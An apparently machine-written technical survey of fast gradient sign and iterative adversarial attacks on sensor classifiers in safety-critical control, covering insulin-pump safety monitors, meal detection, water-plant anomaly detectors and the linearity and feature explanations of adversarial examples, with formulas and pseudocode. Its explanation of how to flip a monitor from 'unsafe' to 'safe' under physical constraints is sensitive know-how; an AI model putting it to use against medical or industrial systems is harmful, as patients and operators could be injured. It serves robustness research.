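# Fast gradient sign attacks on sensor-based classifiers in safety-critical control

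## Sensor classifiers in control systems and how small perturbations mislead them

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a technique for making a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. It shifts every number in the classifier's input by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raises the classifier's error. Researchers at Google devised it in 2014 for image recognition. Others have since tried it on classifiers that use sensor readings from insulin pumps, water treatment plants, industrial machines and vehicles, where a computer or an operator uses the label to control a physical process. Such a control system is safety-critical if its failure can injure people or destroy equipment.

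Whether a changed label leads to injury depends on where the classifier sits in the system and on what else stands between its output and the physical process. An insulin pump's control loop is simple enough to trace in full.

### One cycle of an insulin pump

An automated insulin delivery system for type 1 diabetes connects a wearable glucose sensor to a pump through a control algorithm. Commercial systems commonly adjust the dose every five minutes, according to the review *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*. Suppose the sensor reports that glucose is below the patient's target and still falling. The controller estimates the patient's state from this reading and from the insulin on board, which is the insulin still active from earlier doses. It can then raise, lower or maintain the infusion rate, or stop the infusion, but a software fault causes it to raise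 the rate.

Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, put a safety monitor between the controller and the pump to catch such a command. The monitor is a neural network that takes a window of recent data as input. In one of their designs, the window covers six steps, or 30 minutes, of sensor values and control commands, and each signal is called a channel. The network outputs "unsafe" if it predicts a hazard within a set number of steps, and "safe" otherwise. The hazard may be too much insulin, which can push glucose dangerously low (hypoglycaemia), or too little, which lets it climb too high (hyperglycaemia). Here the correct label is "unsafe", and the monitor withholds the command. If the label had been "safe", the pump would have delivered the insulin and the patient's glucose would have dropped further.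 The next sensor reading would have shown the drop, and the cycle would have begun again. Engineers call the pump the actuator and the patient's body the plant. The whole arrangement is called a closed loop because each output changes the inputs that follow.

The monitor can help only because an unsafe command takes time to cause harm. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) divides the patient's possible states into a safe region, a hazardous region and an intermediate region from which at least one command still leads back to safety. A command is unsafe if it takes the patient into the intermediate region and a hazardous state follows within the period over which the command has an effect. Whether a dose is safe therefore depends on the patient's state at the time, so a monitor that checks commands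 against generic limits will miss some unsafe commands and stop some harmless ones. This is the reason to use a classifier that combines glucose, its trend and the insulin on board. In simulation without attacks, the learned monitors identified unsafe commands more accurately than hand-written rules.

Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues assumed that the sensor data reaching the controller and the monitor were free of faults or protected by other methods, an assumption that an FGSM attack violates. Their learned monitor is a research design. The review *Closed-loop therapy* counts six clinically approved systems and finds that their algorithms usually rely on model predictive control (choosing doses from a glucose forecast), proportional-integral-derivative control (reacting to the size, persistence and speed of the deviation from target) or fuzzy logic (graded if-then rules). A result about a neural-network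 monitor therefore cannot be assumed to apply to these products.

### Three jobs for a classifier

Besides guarding commands, a classifier in a control system can estimate the state on which the controller acts or diagnose faults in the equipment. The consequences of an error differ considerably among these uses.

Meal detection is an example of state estimation. Most current insulin systems rely on the wearer to announce meals. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, replaced the announcement with a neural network that takes in 32 features of the last two hours of glucose and insulin data. When the network's probability of a meal exceeds 0.86, a phone app recommends a dose. In a clinical trial that 13 adults completed, the network detected 20 of 24 meals, on average about 26 minutes after they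 began, and raised four false detections. If the network misses a meal, the patient gets no meal dose and glucose runs high. A false detection may lead to an unneeded dose, which risks hypoglycaemia, although none of the four in the trial produced a high risk score. Participants also had to confirm each dose before the pump delivered it.

In insulin dosing, an error that leads to too much insulin is usually worse than one that leads to too little. *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) gave each misreading of a patient's glucose a severity weight. Mistaking low glucose for high got 64, normal for high 32, and high for low only 8. No clinical specialists helped set these weights, so their order means more than their ratios.

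A classifier's state estimate can go to human operators rather than directly to a controller. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, operators rotate a bent crystal to find the angle at which it steers stray particles into an absorber, while a neural network labels windows of two beam-loss signals. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) describes the two errors the network can make. A false detection may end the search at a poor angle, which leaves the machine less well protected, and a missed detection requires another scan, which uses scarce beam time. The operators look at the trend over many windows before they act, and they usually do this work with low-intensity beams.

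Fault diagnosis looks different. The thin tube that carries insulin under the skin can slip out, leak or fail mechanically, and many such failures do not set off the pump's own pressure alarm, as *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* notes. Howsmon, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation*, built a detector that compares the last hour of glucose and insulin data with the last 24 hours. It uses thresholds and no neural network, but its errors cost what a neural network's errors would cost. It caught 71.8% of failures and gave 0.28 false alarms a day, or about one every three and a half days. An undetected failure leaves the patient without insulin, and prolonged high glucose can lead to ketoacidosis, a serious metabolic emergency. A false alarm costs a check and perhaps a new infusion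 set. (Many of the "false" alarms were not useless: the median glucose when they sounded was 292 mg/dL, far above the normal range, often after a meal for which the patient had taken too little insulin.)

A single false alarm does little harm, but people may stop responding when false alarms are frequent. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* reports a survey in which about a quarter of parents and caregivers of children with diabetes admitted that they did not respond when glucose alarms went off repeatedly. An attacker who can only cause false alarms can therefore still do harm, because people who have stopped responding will miss real alarms.

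When a monitor can block a controller's commands, a missed alarm does harm only if the controller has already issued an unsafe command, through a fault or a second attack. A false alarm can do harm by itself. One of the rules that Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh list makes stopping insulin unsafe whenever glucose is above target, and a monitor that wrongly blocks a needed dose creates the situation this rule forbids. It therefore seems doubtful that false alarms merely reduce availability when the monitor can withhold treatment. Elnawawy and colleagues take the usual view that missed detections can kill while false alarms only reduce availability, which seems right for monitors that only give warnings.

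### Terms of the attack

Let x be the window, a list of n numbers, and let y be its correct label. A *perturbation* η is a list of n small changes, and x + η is an *adversarial example* if it is close to x but the classifier gives it a different label. In one example from Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh, a tiny change turned a monitor's output from "unsafe" with 93.39% confidence to "safe" with 99.98% confidence.

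FGSM measures how close the altered input is to the original by the *max norm*, the size of the largest single change, so a perturbation of +2, −5 and +1 has max norm 5. The attacker must keep the max norm at or below a limit called *epsilon* (ε), which restricts how much any one reading can change but not how many readings can change. Developers usually rescale each channel before training, often to a standard deviation of 1, and ε is then in the rescaled units. If a glucose channel with a standard deviation of 40 mg/dL were rescaled this way, an ε of 0.1 would allow every reading to shift by up to 4 mg/dL.

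Training a classifier means lowering its *loss*, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The *loss gradient* lists, for each input value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. FGSM uses only the signs in this list, adding ε to each input value where the sign is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative.

An attacker needs the model and its parameters to compute the gradient directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls an attack *white-box* if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, *black-box* if the attacker has little or none, and *grey-box* if the attacker's knowledge falls in between. A black-box attacker can train a substitute model and compute a perturbation on it, which may also fool the real model because of *transferability*,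 the tendency of perturbations to work across models. Definitions of these categories vary. Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh describe a black-box attacker who cannot see the model but can query it and knows which features it uses. Under the institute's definitions, knowing the features would arguably make the attack grey-box.

A *targeted* attack is meant to produce a particular wrong label, while any wrong label will do for an *untargeted* one. The two are equivalent when the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", because each input has just one wrong label. FGSM then pushes the classifier towards a missed alarm if the window contains an unsafe command, and towards a false alarm if the window is harmless.

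All of this happens at test time, when the trained model is in use. Vassilev and colleagues call it *evasion*, while *poisoning* corrupts the training data or the model itself before deployment. FGSM is an evasion method and doesn't require access to the training process.

Research on adversarial perturbations does not always assume an attacker. Fink and colleagues are concerned with background radiation and sensor fluctuations, and they use attack algorithms to search for the worst case that plausible noise could produce. Such a test can expose a weakness, but it does not measure how likely ordinary noise is to trigger it.

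### From images to time series

Evasion attacks predate deep learning, and Vassilev and colleagues trace them to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. Their modern history begins in December 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that changes too small to see could make image classifiers fail, and introduced the term "adversarial examples". Random noise was far less harmful than these perturbations. One classifier still recognised about half of a set of handwritten digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but got none right after much smaller perturbations designed to mislead it. Many of the perturbations also fooled networks with other designs or other training data. Finding each one took a slow numerical search, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow,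 Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced a year later with a single gradient computation, the "fast" in FGSM. Time series got little attention until *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) tested FGSM and an iterative version of it on all 85 datasets of a public archive and lowered a strong classifier's accuracy on all but one. FGSM now often serves as a baseline for newer attacks, as it does in *GENADA* (2026).

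### What each kind of evidence can establish

Claims about the danger of FGSM rest on evidence of four kinds, and authors do not always keep them apart.

A mathematical argument covers every case that meets its assumptions. Goodfellow and colleagues could show exactly how much a perturbation of size ε can change the output of a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. For deep networks, they offered the same reasoning as a hypothesis and tested it by experiment. It is also possible to prove that no perturbation up to a given size changes the label of a given window, but such a proof is hard to compute for a neural network. Neither kind of proof establishes whether an attacker can access the sensor data.

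Tests on recorded data measure how often labels change at a given ε. A successful attack proves that a window's label can be changed within that limit, but a failed attack does not prove that it can't, because, as Fink and colleagues point out, gradient methods do not search every permitted perturbation. Recorded data also cannot show how the system would respond to a changed label. Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh collected their data from simulated pumps and patients but perturbed it only afterward, so their error rates measure changed labels rather than harm to patients.

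Testing whether a wrong label leads to a hazard requires letting the plant respond, in a simulator or on a physical testbed. The attack may fail because the next few readings correct the error, or errors may accumulate. The results are only as good as the model of the plant. Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues compared their simulations of meal detection with a trial. The simulations had predicted that the network would detect 79% to 90% of meals of the size eaten in the trial, and it detected 83%, although the margin of error is wide with 24 meals. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026), a review of 69 studies, found that simulations generally gave more false positives than tests on people. Neither comparison involved an attack, and a simulator that is accurate for ordinary meals may be less accurate for the states into which an attacker would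 drive the patient.

Observation of deployed systems is the only direct evidence of what attackers do. The real evasion cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe come from face recognition and phishing detection, where attackers used wigs, masks and cropped or blurred images. Running an attack algorithm against a deployed model, as Fink's team did with CERN's classifier, shows that the model has a weakness, not that anyone has exploited it. An absence of reported incidents may mean that nobody has tried, or that investigators mistook a successful perturbation for sensor noise.

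## Why one step along the gradient's sign is enough

An attacker who can change each input by up to ε wants the permitted perturbation that raises the classifier's loss the most. This is hard to find for a neural network because the loss can rise and fall many times within the permitted range. FGSM avoids the search by treating the loss as a linear function of the input, so that a few lines of algebra give the best perturbation. It is harder to explain why that perturbation so often works on networks that are highly nonlinear.

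### Deriving the perturbation

Write L(x) for the loss on window x with its correct label, holding the model's parameters fixed. Let g be the loss gradient, with one entry gᵢ for each input. For a small perturbation η, the first-order approximation of the loss is

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

The attacker cannot change L(x), so the task is to make the remaining sum as large as possible while keeping every ηᵢ between −ε and +ε. The max norm limits each entry separately, which means the attacker can also maximise each term separately. The term gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the greatest permitted size:

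ηᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ)

The predicted rise in loss is then ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gᵢ. An input that barely affects the loss moves as far as the most influential one, because the max norm limits each input separately, so moving one doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

The best perturbation is different under a Euclidean limit, which caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes. All the inputs share this limit, so a larger change to one leaves less room to change the others, and the attacker should change the more influential inputs more. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum above is at most the length of g times the length of η, and it reaches that value only when η points the same way as g. The best perturbation is therefore the gradient rescaled to length ε. For a gradient of (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, FGSM gives (+0.1, −0.1) and a predicted rise of 0.7,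 while the Euclidean limit gives (+0.06, −0.08) and a predicted rise of 0.5.

The same ε means different things under the two limits. A perturbation that moves 300 inputs by 0.1 each has a Euclidean length of about 1.7. Published formulas do not always make this difference clear. The FGSM formula in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016), the manual of a widely used attack library, omits the sign function, so it describes an unscaled step along the gradient.

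Computing g takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass. The backward pass is the procedure that training uses to adjust the parameters (backpropagation), carried through to the inputs. The whole method fits in a few lines:

```
function FGSM(model, x, y, ε):
    L ← loss(model(x), y)
    g ← gradient of L with respect to x
    x_adv ← x + ε · sign(g)
    return x_adv, clipped to the valid range of each input
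```

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t and lowers its loss by subtracting ε · sign(g) from the input, with g computed for t instead of the correct label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used this version in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* because ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has so many categories that an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. They targeted the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. For a monitor with only two labels, the targeted and untargeted formulas give the same perturbation.

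### A linear alarm with 300 inputs

The approximation is exact for a classifier that computes a weighted sum. For example, an alarm might have 300 inputs, from six channels over 50 time steps. It multiplies each input by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, adds the results to get a score s, and computes the probability of "unsafe" as 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the alarm sounds above 50%, a window with a score of +1.2 sets it off, because that score gives a probability of 77%.

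With ε = 0.1, FGSM lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative weight, each by 0.1. Each change takes only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 off the score, but all 300 changes lower it, so it falls by 1.5, to −0.3. The probability is now 43%, and the alarm does not sound.

Random changes of the same size barely move the score. If each input independently goes up or down by 0.1, the effects mostly cancel, and the score shifts by about 0.09 (one standard deviation, 0.005 × √300). Silencing the alarm would take a shift almost 14 times as large. A classifier can therefore tolerate considerable sensor noise and still fail under an FGSM perturbation no larger than the noise. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that if the weights have average size m, FGSM moves the score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and ε is the most that any input changes. This shift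 grows in proportion to n, while the random shift grows only with √n.

With 24 inputs and the same weights, FGSM moves the score by only 0.12 and the alarm still reports 75%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the protection from having fewer inputs, because a model with fewer inputs would normally learn larger weights. If the inputs are independent and the weights grow until ordinary windows produce the same spread of scores as before, each weight is about 0.18 and FGSM moves the score by 0.42. That is still less than a third of 1.5, which is one reason to expect short sensor windows to be harder to attack than images.

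### What the attack achieved in 2014

The first tests used ε = 0.25 on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (no ink) to 1 (ink). Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, the same kind of model as the alarm above, to tell 3s from 7s. FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For this model, FGSM finds the perturbation that raises the loss most within the limit, so a more elaborate attack could not have raised it further.

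On all ten digits, a softmax classifier (the many-label version of logistic regression) misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A maxout network, a neural network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%. It made fewer errors than the softmax classifier, but its average confidence in them was higher (97.6% against 79.3%). On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images at an ε of about a fifth of the inputs' standard deviation.

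An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the full range. The justification was that these digits are essentially black and white, so people can still read them after such a change. That argument does not apply to a sensor whose intermediate values are all meaningful. But a well-known demonstration on a photograph needed an ε of only 0.007, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

The results are now mainly of historical interest, since none of these models had any defence, but the explanation that came with them has stayed relevant for longer.

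### Are neural networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave too linearly. Before 2014, researchers had tended to blame the networks' extreme non-linearity, perhaps together with overfitting. Designers favour components such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, because networks made of nearly linear parts are easy to train. If the whole network behaves almost linearly, the arithmetic of the 300-input alarm also applies to it.

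"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" supports the linear explanation with more than the attack's success. As ε increased steadily along the FGSM direction for one digit, the scores of the ten classes changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range. An ensemble of twelve networks still got 91.1% of the altered digits wrong, which is evidence against the idea that each network has its own flaw that averaging would remove. Linearity also explains why the attacks transfer between models, if models trained for the same task learn similar weights. On altered digits that both the maxout network and the softmax classifier got wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The agreement was 54.3% with a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern and is much less linear.

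A linear model with many inputs is vulnerable. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how close a trained network is to linear over the distance that FGSM moves. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each. Their algorithm follows the straight line from an image to its FGSM version and finds every boundary that the line crosses. The lines crossed many regions, so the linear account is not exactly true. For normally trained networks, FGSM lines had a median of 1.36 times as many linear pieces per unit of length as lines in random directions, although the ratio was below one for about a quarter of the lines.

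The number of pieces is an imprecise measure, because the slope may hardly change from one piece to the next. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way. The average error was above 250%, and they concluded that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false.

That seems right for networks near real images, but it is less clear that it rules out the mechanism. They describe comparing whole gradients, which have one entry for every input. The success of FGSM depends on a single number, the rate at which the loss rises along the step. That number can stay positive even when individual entries change a great deal.

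The attack can work even when the linear approximation is poor. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) compared a one-step attack with an iterative one on Inception v3, an image classifier, in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. On average, the single step reached only about 19% of the iterative attack's loss, but it still raised the error rate from 22.0% to 69.6%. To change a label, a perturbation only has to cross the boundary between two classes, which can happen far below the maximum loss.

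Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary ones, so the robust networks were more linear. This can still fit the 2014 account, because small changes to the inputs of a linear function barely change its output if its weights are small enough. The 300-input alarm was vulnerable because the sizes of its weights added up to a large total. However, the finding does undermine the advice that designers should protect networks by making them less linear.

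Theory gives some support to the weaker reading. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) studies untrained, fully connected networks with random weights. It proves that one step along the gradient flips the sign of the output with a probability that approaches one as the input dimension grows, even though the step becomes vanishingly small relative to the input. Unlike earlier proofs, this one doesn't limit the network's width. It also requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input.

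The theorem has limits that matter for sensor classifiers. It uses the Euclidean norm and the plain gradient, and it holds as the number of inputs goes to infinity, so it is of little use for a window of 24 numbers. Training also changes the weights. Montanari and Wu mention a related result for trained two-layer networks, but it requires the number of training examples to be at most about the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 17 examples for 300 inputs.

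### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

The linear account explains how small changes add up, but not why training would produce weights that leave a model so exposed. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the weights follow real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robust if the correlation remains when an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation to each input. A *non-robust feature* is useful but loses or reverses its correlation under attack.

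A simple case shows how the two accounts fit together. Suppose each of 300 normalised readings averages +0.05 in unsafe windows and −0.05 in safe ones, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A single reading barely helps to predict the label, but the sign of the total gives the right label 81% of the time. This pattern is really in the data, so any training method that rewards accuracy will use it. If an attacker then shifts every reading by 0.1 against the correct label, the pattern reverses and the sign of the total is right only 19% of the time.

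To test whether real networks depend on such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the image to match. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked as cats. They trained a new network from scratch on this dataset and tested it on correctly labelled, unperturbed images. If the perturbations were only quirks of the first network, the new network should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It reached 63.3% when the wrong labels were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% for normal training.

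A second version of the experiment gives fairly good evidence that the result did not depend on visible traces of the new label leaking into the images. Each class always received the same wrong label, so the visible content of the images would teach the new network to give wrong answers on normal images. The network still reached 43.7% accuracy on normal images.

They also tried the reverse, rebuilding the training images to keep mainly the features that an attack-resistant network uses. With ordinary training on these images, a network classified 48.2% of test images correctly under a small Euclidean attack, compared with 4.5% when trained the same way on the original images. Part of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data. Training directly against attacks gave 82.5%, so rebuilding the images achieved only part of that improvement.

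Ilyas and colleagues say that their results do not exclude other causes, and they cite adversarial examples constructed to avoid non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way that natural image features are. One gradient step also fools the random networks, which have learned nothing from data, so patterns in the data cannot be the only cause.

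More recent work looks for the cause in how networks store features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is still no consensus on the mechanism, and propose *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that activating one feature partly activates others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also argues that attacks exploit this interference. In small artificial models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In the one full-size image network they report on, they showed only that training for robustness reduced superposition, which leaves open what had made the network vulnerable. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this with the older account by arguing that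 robust training discards non-robust features, and that a network with fewer features to store has less need to overlap them.

The 2014 explanation holds up only in a narrower form. Many small changes in the right direction do add up, and a single gradient often gives a good enough direction. The evidence does not support the further claims that networks are close to linear around real inputs, or that linearity is the main reason they fail. The experiments in this dispute have mostly used images and toy data, so applying either account to a classifier of sensor windows is largely extrapolation.

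### Overshoot and iterative attacks

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original window, and then moves the full distance. If the loss curves along the way, the step can go too far. Suppose moving every input a distance d in the FGSM direction changes the loss by 20d − 250d². The slope at the start is 20, so for ε = 0.1 the linear approximation predicts a rise of 2.0. The loss actually falls by 0.5, making the classifier more confident in the correct answer. A move of 0.04 would have raised the loss by 0.4.

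An attacker can avoid this by taking small steps and computing a new gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this as the *basic iterative method* (BIM). Starting from x₀ = x, it repeats

xₖ₊₁ = Clip( xₖ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at xₖ) )

where α is a step size smaller than ε, and Clip moves any input that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. In the example above, two steps of 0.02 reach the peak. The new gradients can also change the direction of individual inputs, since raising one reading may alter whether the attacker should raise or lower another.

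*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a form of *projected gradient descent* (PGD) that applies the same update but starts at a random point within the permitted range, and often repeats the run from several such points. "Projection" means moving a point back into the permitted set, which for the max norm amounts to clipping. On the image classifiers the team tested, runs from 100,000 random starting points ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. The team conjectured from these results, but did not prove, that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

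Kurakin and colleagues' experiments on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images show this overshoot. With pixel values from 0 to 255, FGSM halved the accuracy of Inception v3 at an ε of 2. Accuracy then stayed at about the same level until ε reached 32. If the network had been linear, a perturbation 16 times as large would have done far more damage. Accuracy approached zero only at much larger values, where people could no longer recognise the images either. BIM was a more effective attack than FGSM for every ε below 48.

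Computing even one additional gradient affects how well an attack works. Tramèr and colleagues tried three attacks that need little computation, all aimed at the least likely label with ε = 16/256, on the ordinary Inception v3 and on a copy trained partly on one-step adversarial examples.

| Attack | Error, ordinary network | Error, network trained on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
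| Small random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The second column of errors is more instructive. Against the single-step attack, the special training seemed to have nearly solved the problem, since the network's error was not far above its 22.0% error on unaltered images. But adding a random nudge before the gradient step brought back most of the vulnerability. The network's loss curved so sharply close to each image that the gradient there pointed in a direction of little use to an attacker, even though harmful perturbations were still easy to find. Researchers call this *gradient masking*.

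Training against FGSM can produce gradient masking because a network can lower its training loss either by becoming robust to attack or by curving its loss surface near the training points so that FGSM produces weak perturbations. The training objective doesn't favour robustness over masking. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports the same pattern in another image network. Early in training, FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts, but by the end PGD raised it far more.

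Without gradient masking, a one-step attack can be only modestly weaker than a multi-step one. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD, and it classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They note that for small ε the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD.

A single step is sometimes the better choice for an attacker. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone. Among images that had fooled the classifier with high confidence in digital form at ε = 16, photographing them restored the correct label for 5.1% of those made with FGSM, 60.0% of those made with BIM and 87.5% of those made with the iterative least-likely-label attack. They attribute this to iterative methods finding subtler perturbations, which depend on exact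 pixel values. FGSM perturbations also transfer better. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked networks with perturbations computed on other networks, the FGSM ones were the strongest they tested. An attacker who lacks the model's parameters, or whose changes must pass through a real sensor, may therefore lose little by using a single step.

Good accuracy under FGSM is weak evidence that a classifier is robust. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7, on pixel values between 0 and 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by slightly more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. FGSM must therefore have missed perturbations that would have fooled the classifier.

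*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats FGSM results as useful mainly for detecting gradient masking. A multi-step attack should do at least as well as a single step with the same ε. If FGSM succeeds on inputs where the multi-step attack fails, the tester should suspect masked gradients or a badly configured attack before believing the classifier is robust.

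## What changes when the input is a sensor signal instead of an image

The pixels of an image share one scale, each can change slightly without contradicting the others, and the attacker has the whole image before the attack begins. A window of sensor readings usually lacks all three properties. The FGSM formula still gives a perturbation for such a window, but the altered readings may be physically impossible, inconsistent with other readings, or ready too late to send.

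### Epsilon in physical units

In the earlier glucose example, after dividing by the standard deviation, an ε of 0.1 allowed a shift of 4 mg/dL. For insulin on board, with a standard deviation of 1.5 units, the same ε allows a shift of 0.15 units. Both shifts are equally large relative to how much each signal normally varies.

Without rescaling, no single ε suits both channels. An ε of 4 lets glucose move by 4 mg/dL, but it also lets insulin on board move by 4 units, so a patient with 1 unit might appear to have 5 or an impossible −3. An ε of 0.15 keeps insulin on board plausible but barely changes glucose, so withstanding that attack is almost no evidence that a classifier is robust to false glucose readings.

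The method of rescaling matters too. Another common choice maps the lowest value in the data to 0 and the highest to 1. If glucose runs from 40 to 400 mg/dL, an ε of 0.1 allows a shift of 36 mg/dL, nine times as much as before. Results reported for the same ε in two papers may therefore come from attacks of very different sizes.

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) studies models that approximate heat and flow calculations for nuclear plants. It converts its search limits of −1 to +1 standard deviation back into physical units, and they fall inside the plant's operating range for every input. The paper concludes that no detector watching one channel at a time could tell the altered values from normal readings. That seems right for a detector that only checks ranges, but a sudden jump between two normal values, or a combination of values that never occur together,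 can still look suspicious.

### Valves and pumps

Some channels take only a few values, so they cannot change by a small amount. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses data from a research-scale water treatment plant in which about half of the 51 channels are valves and pumps. After rescaling, a pump is either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and a valve is 0 (moving), 0.5 (closed) or 1 (open). An ε of 0.1 could put a pump at 0.9, a state that does not exist. The paper therefore uses a different ε for each type of channel (0.01 or 0.1 for sensors, 0.5 for valves and 1 for pumps) and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1.

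An attack step flips a pump completely if the gradient's sign points towards the other state. If the sign points off the end of the scale, clipping leaves the pump unchanged. A flip is not a small perturbation, so the gradient, which describes the effect of a tiny change, is a poor guide to what the flip will do. For valves, the attack also depends on an arbitrary numbering of the states. "Closed" is coded between "moving" and "open", and this order determines which state a step of 0.5 can reach.

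A false pump or valve state may also contradict the sensors. One rule in this plant requires the inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the tank level falls to 500 mm. In Jia and colleagues' tests, a rule checker, which uses fixed logic to test such relations, caught 88.12% of the perturbations made without regard to the rules.

### Relations between sensors

Sensor readings also constrain one another. *ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an electric current that divides between two branches. The main-line reading must equal the sum of the two branch readings, so an attacker who changes the three readings by η₁, η₂ and η₃ must keep η₁ = η₂ + η₃. More generally, if the true readings m satisfy a set of linear equations Φm = c, the altered readings satisfy them only if Φη = 0. With r compromised readings and k independent equations, the attacker can choose only r −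 k of the changes freely.

Keeping the main meter's reading equal to the sum of the branch readings weakens the attack by an amount that depends on the gradient. For a gradient of (1, −2, 3) and ε = 0.1, FGSM gives the perturbation (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1) and a predicted rise in loss of 0.6. This perturbation is inconsistent because it raises the main meter's reading but leaves the sum of the branches unchanged. The best consistent perturbation is (0, −0.1, +0.1), which still gives a predicted rise of 0.5. For a gradient of (1, −1, −1), FGSM predicts a rise of 0.3, but every consistent perturbation gives exactly zero because a classifier with that gradient responds only to a mismatch between the meters, which the attacker has to avoid.

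Li and colleagues combined these physical limits with two others. Their attacker can read and change only some of the sensors, and must compute each perturbation within one sampling period. The attacker fills in the unknown readings with samples from historical data and looks for one perturbation that works for most of the samples.

They tested the method on a simulated power grid and on seven flow meters from the same water plant. The relations in the water plant are mostly inequalities. For instance, the flow at one stage cannot exceed the flow at the stage before it. An inequality restricts the attacker only when the readings reach its boundary. The attacker's goal was to get false data past a neural-network detector, so a larger error was better. The table gives the Euclidean length of the error in the water plant.

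| Compromised flow meters | No physical limits, white-box | Physical limits, white-box | Physical limits, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.24 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.85 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 4.31 | 1.05 | 0.41 |

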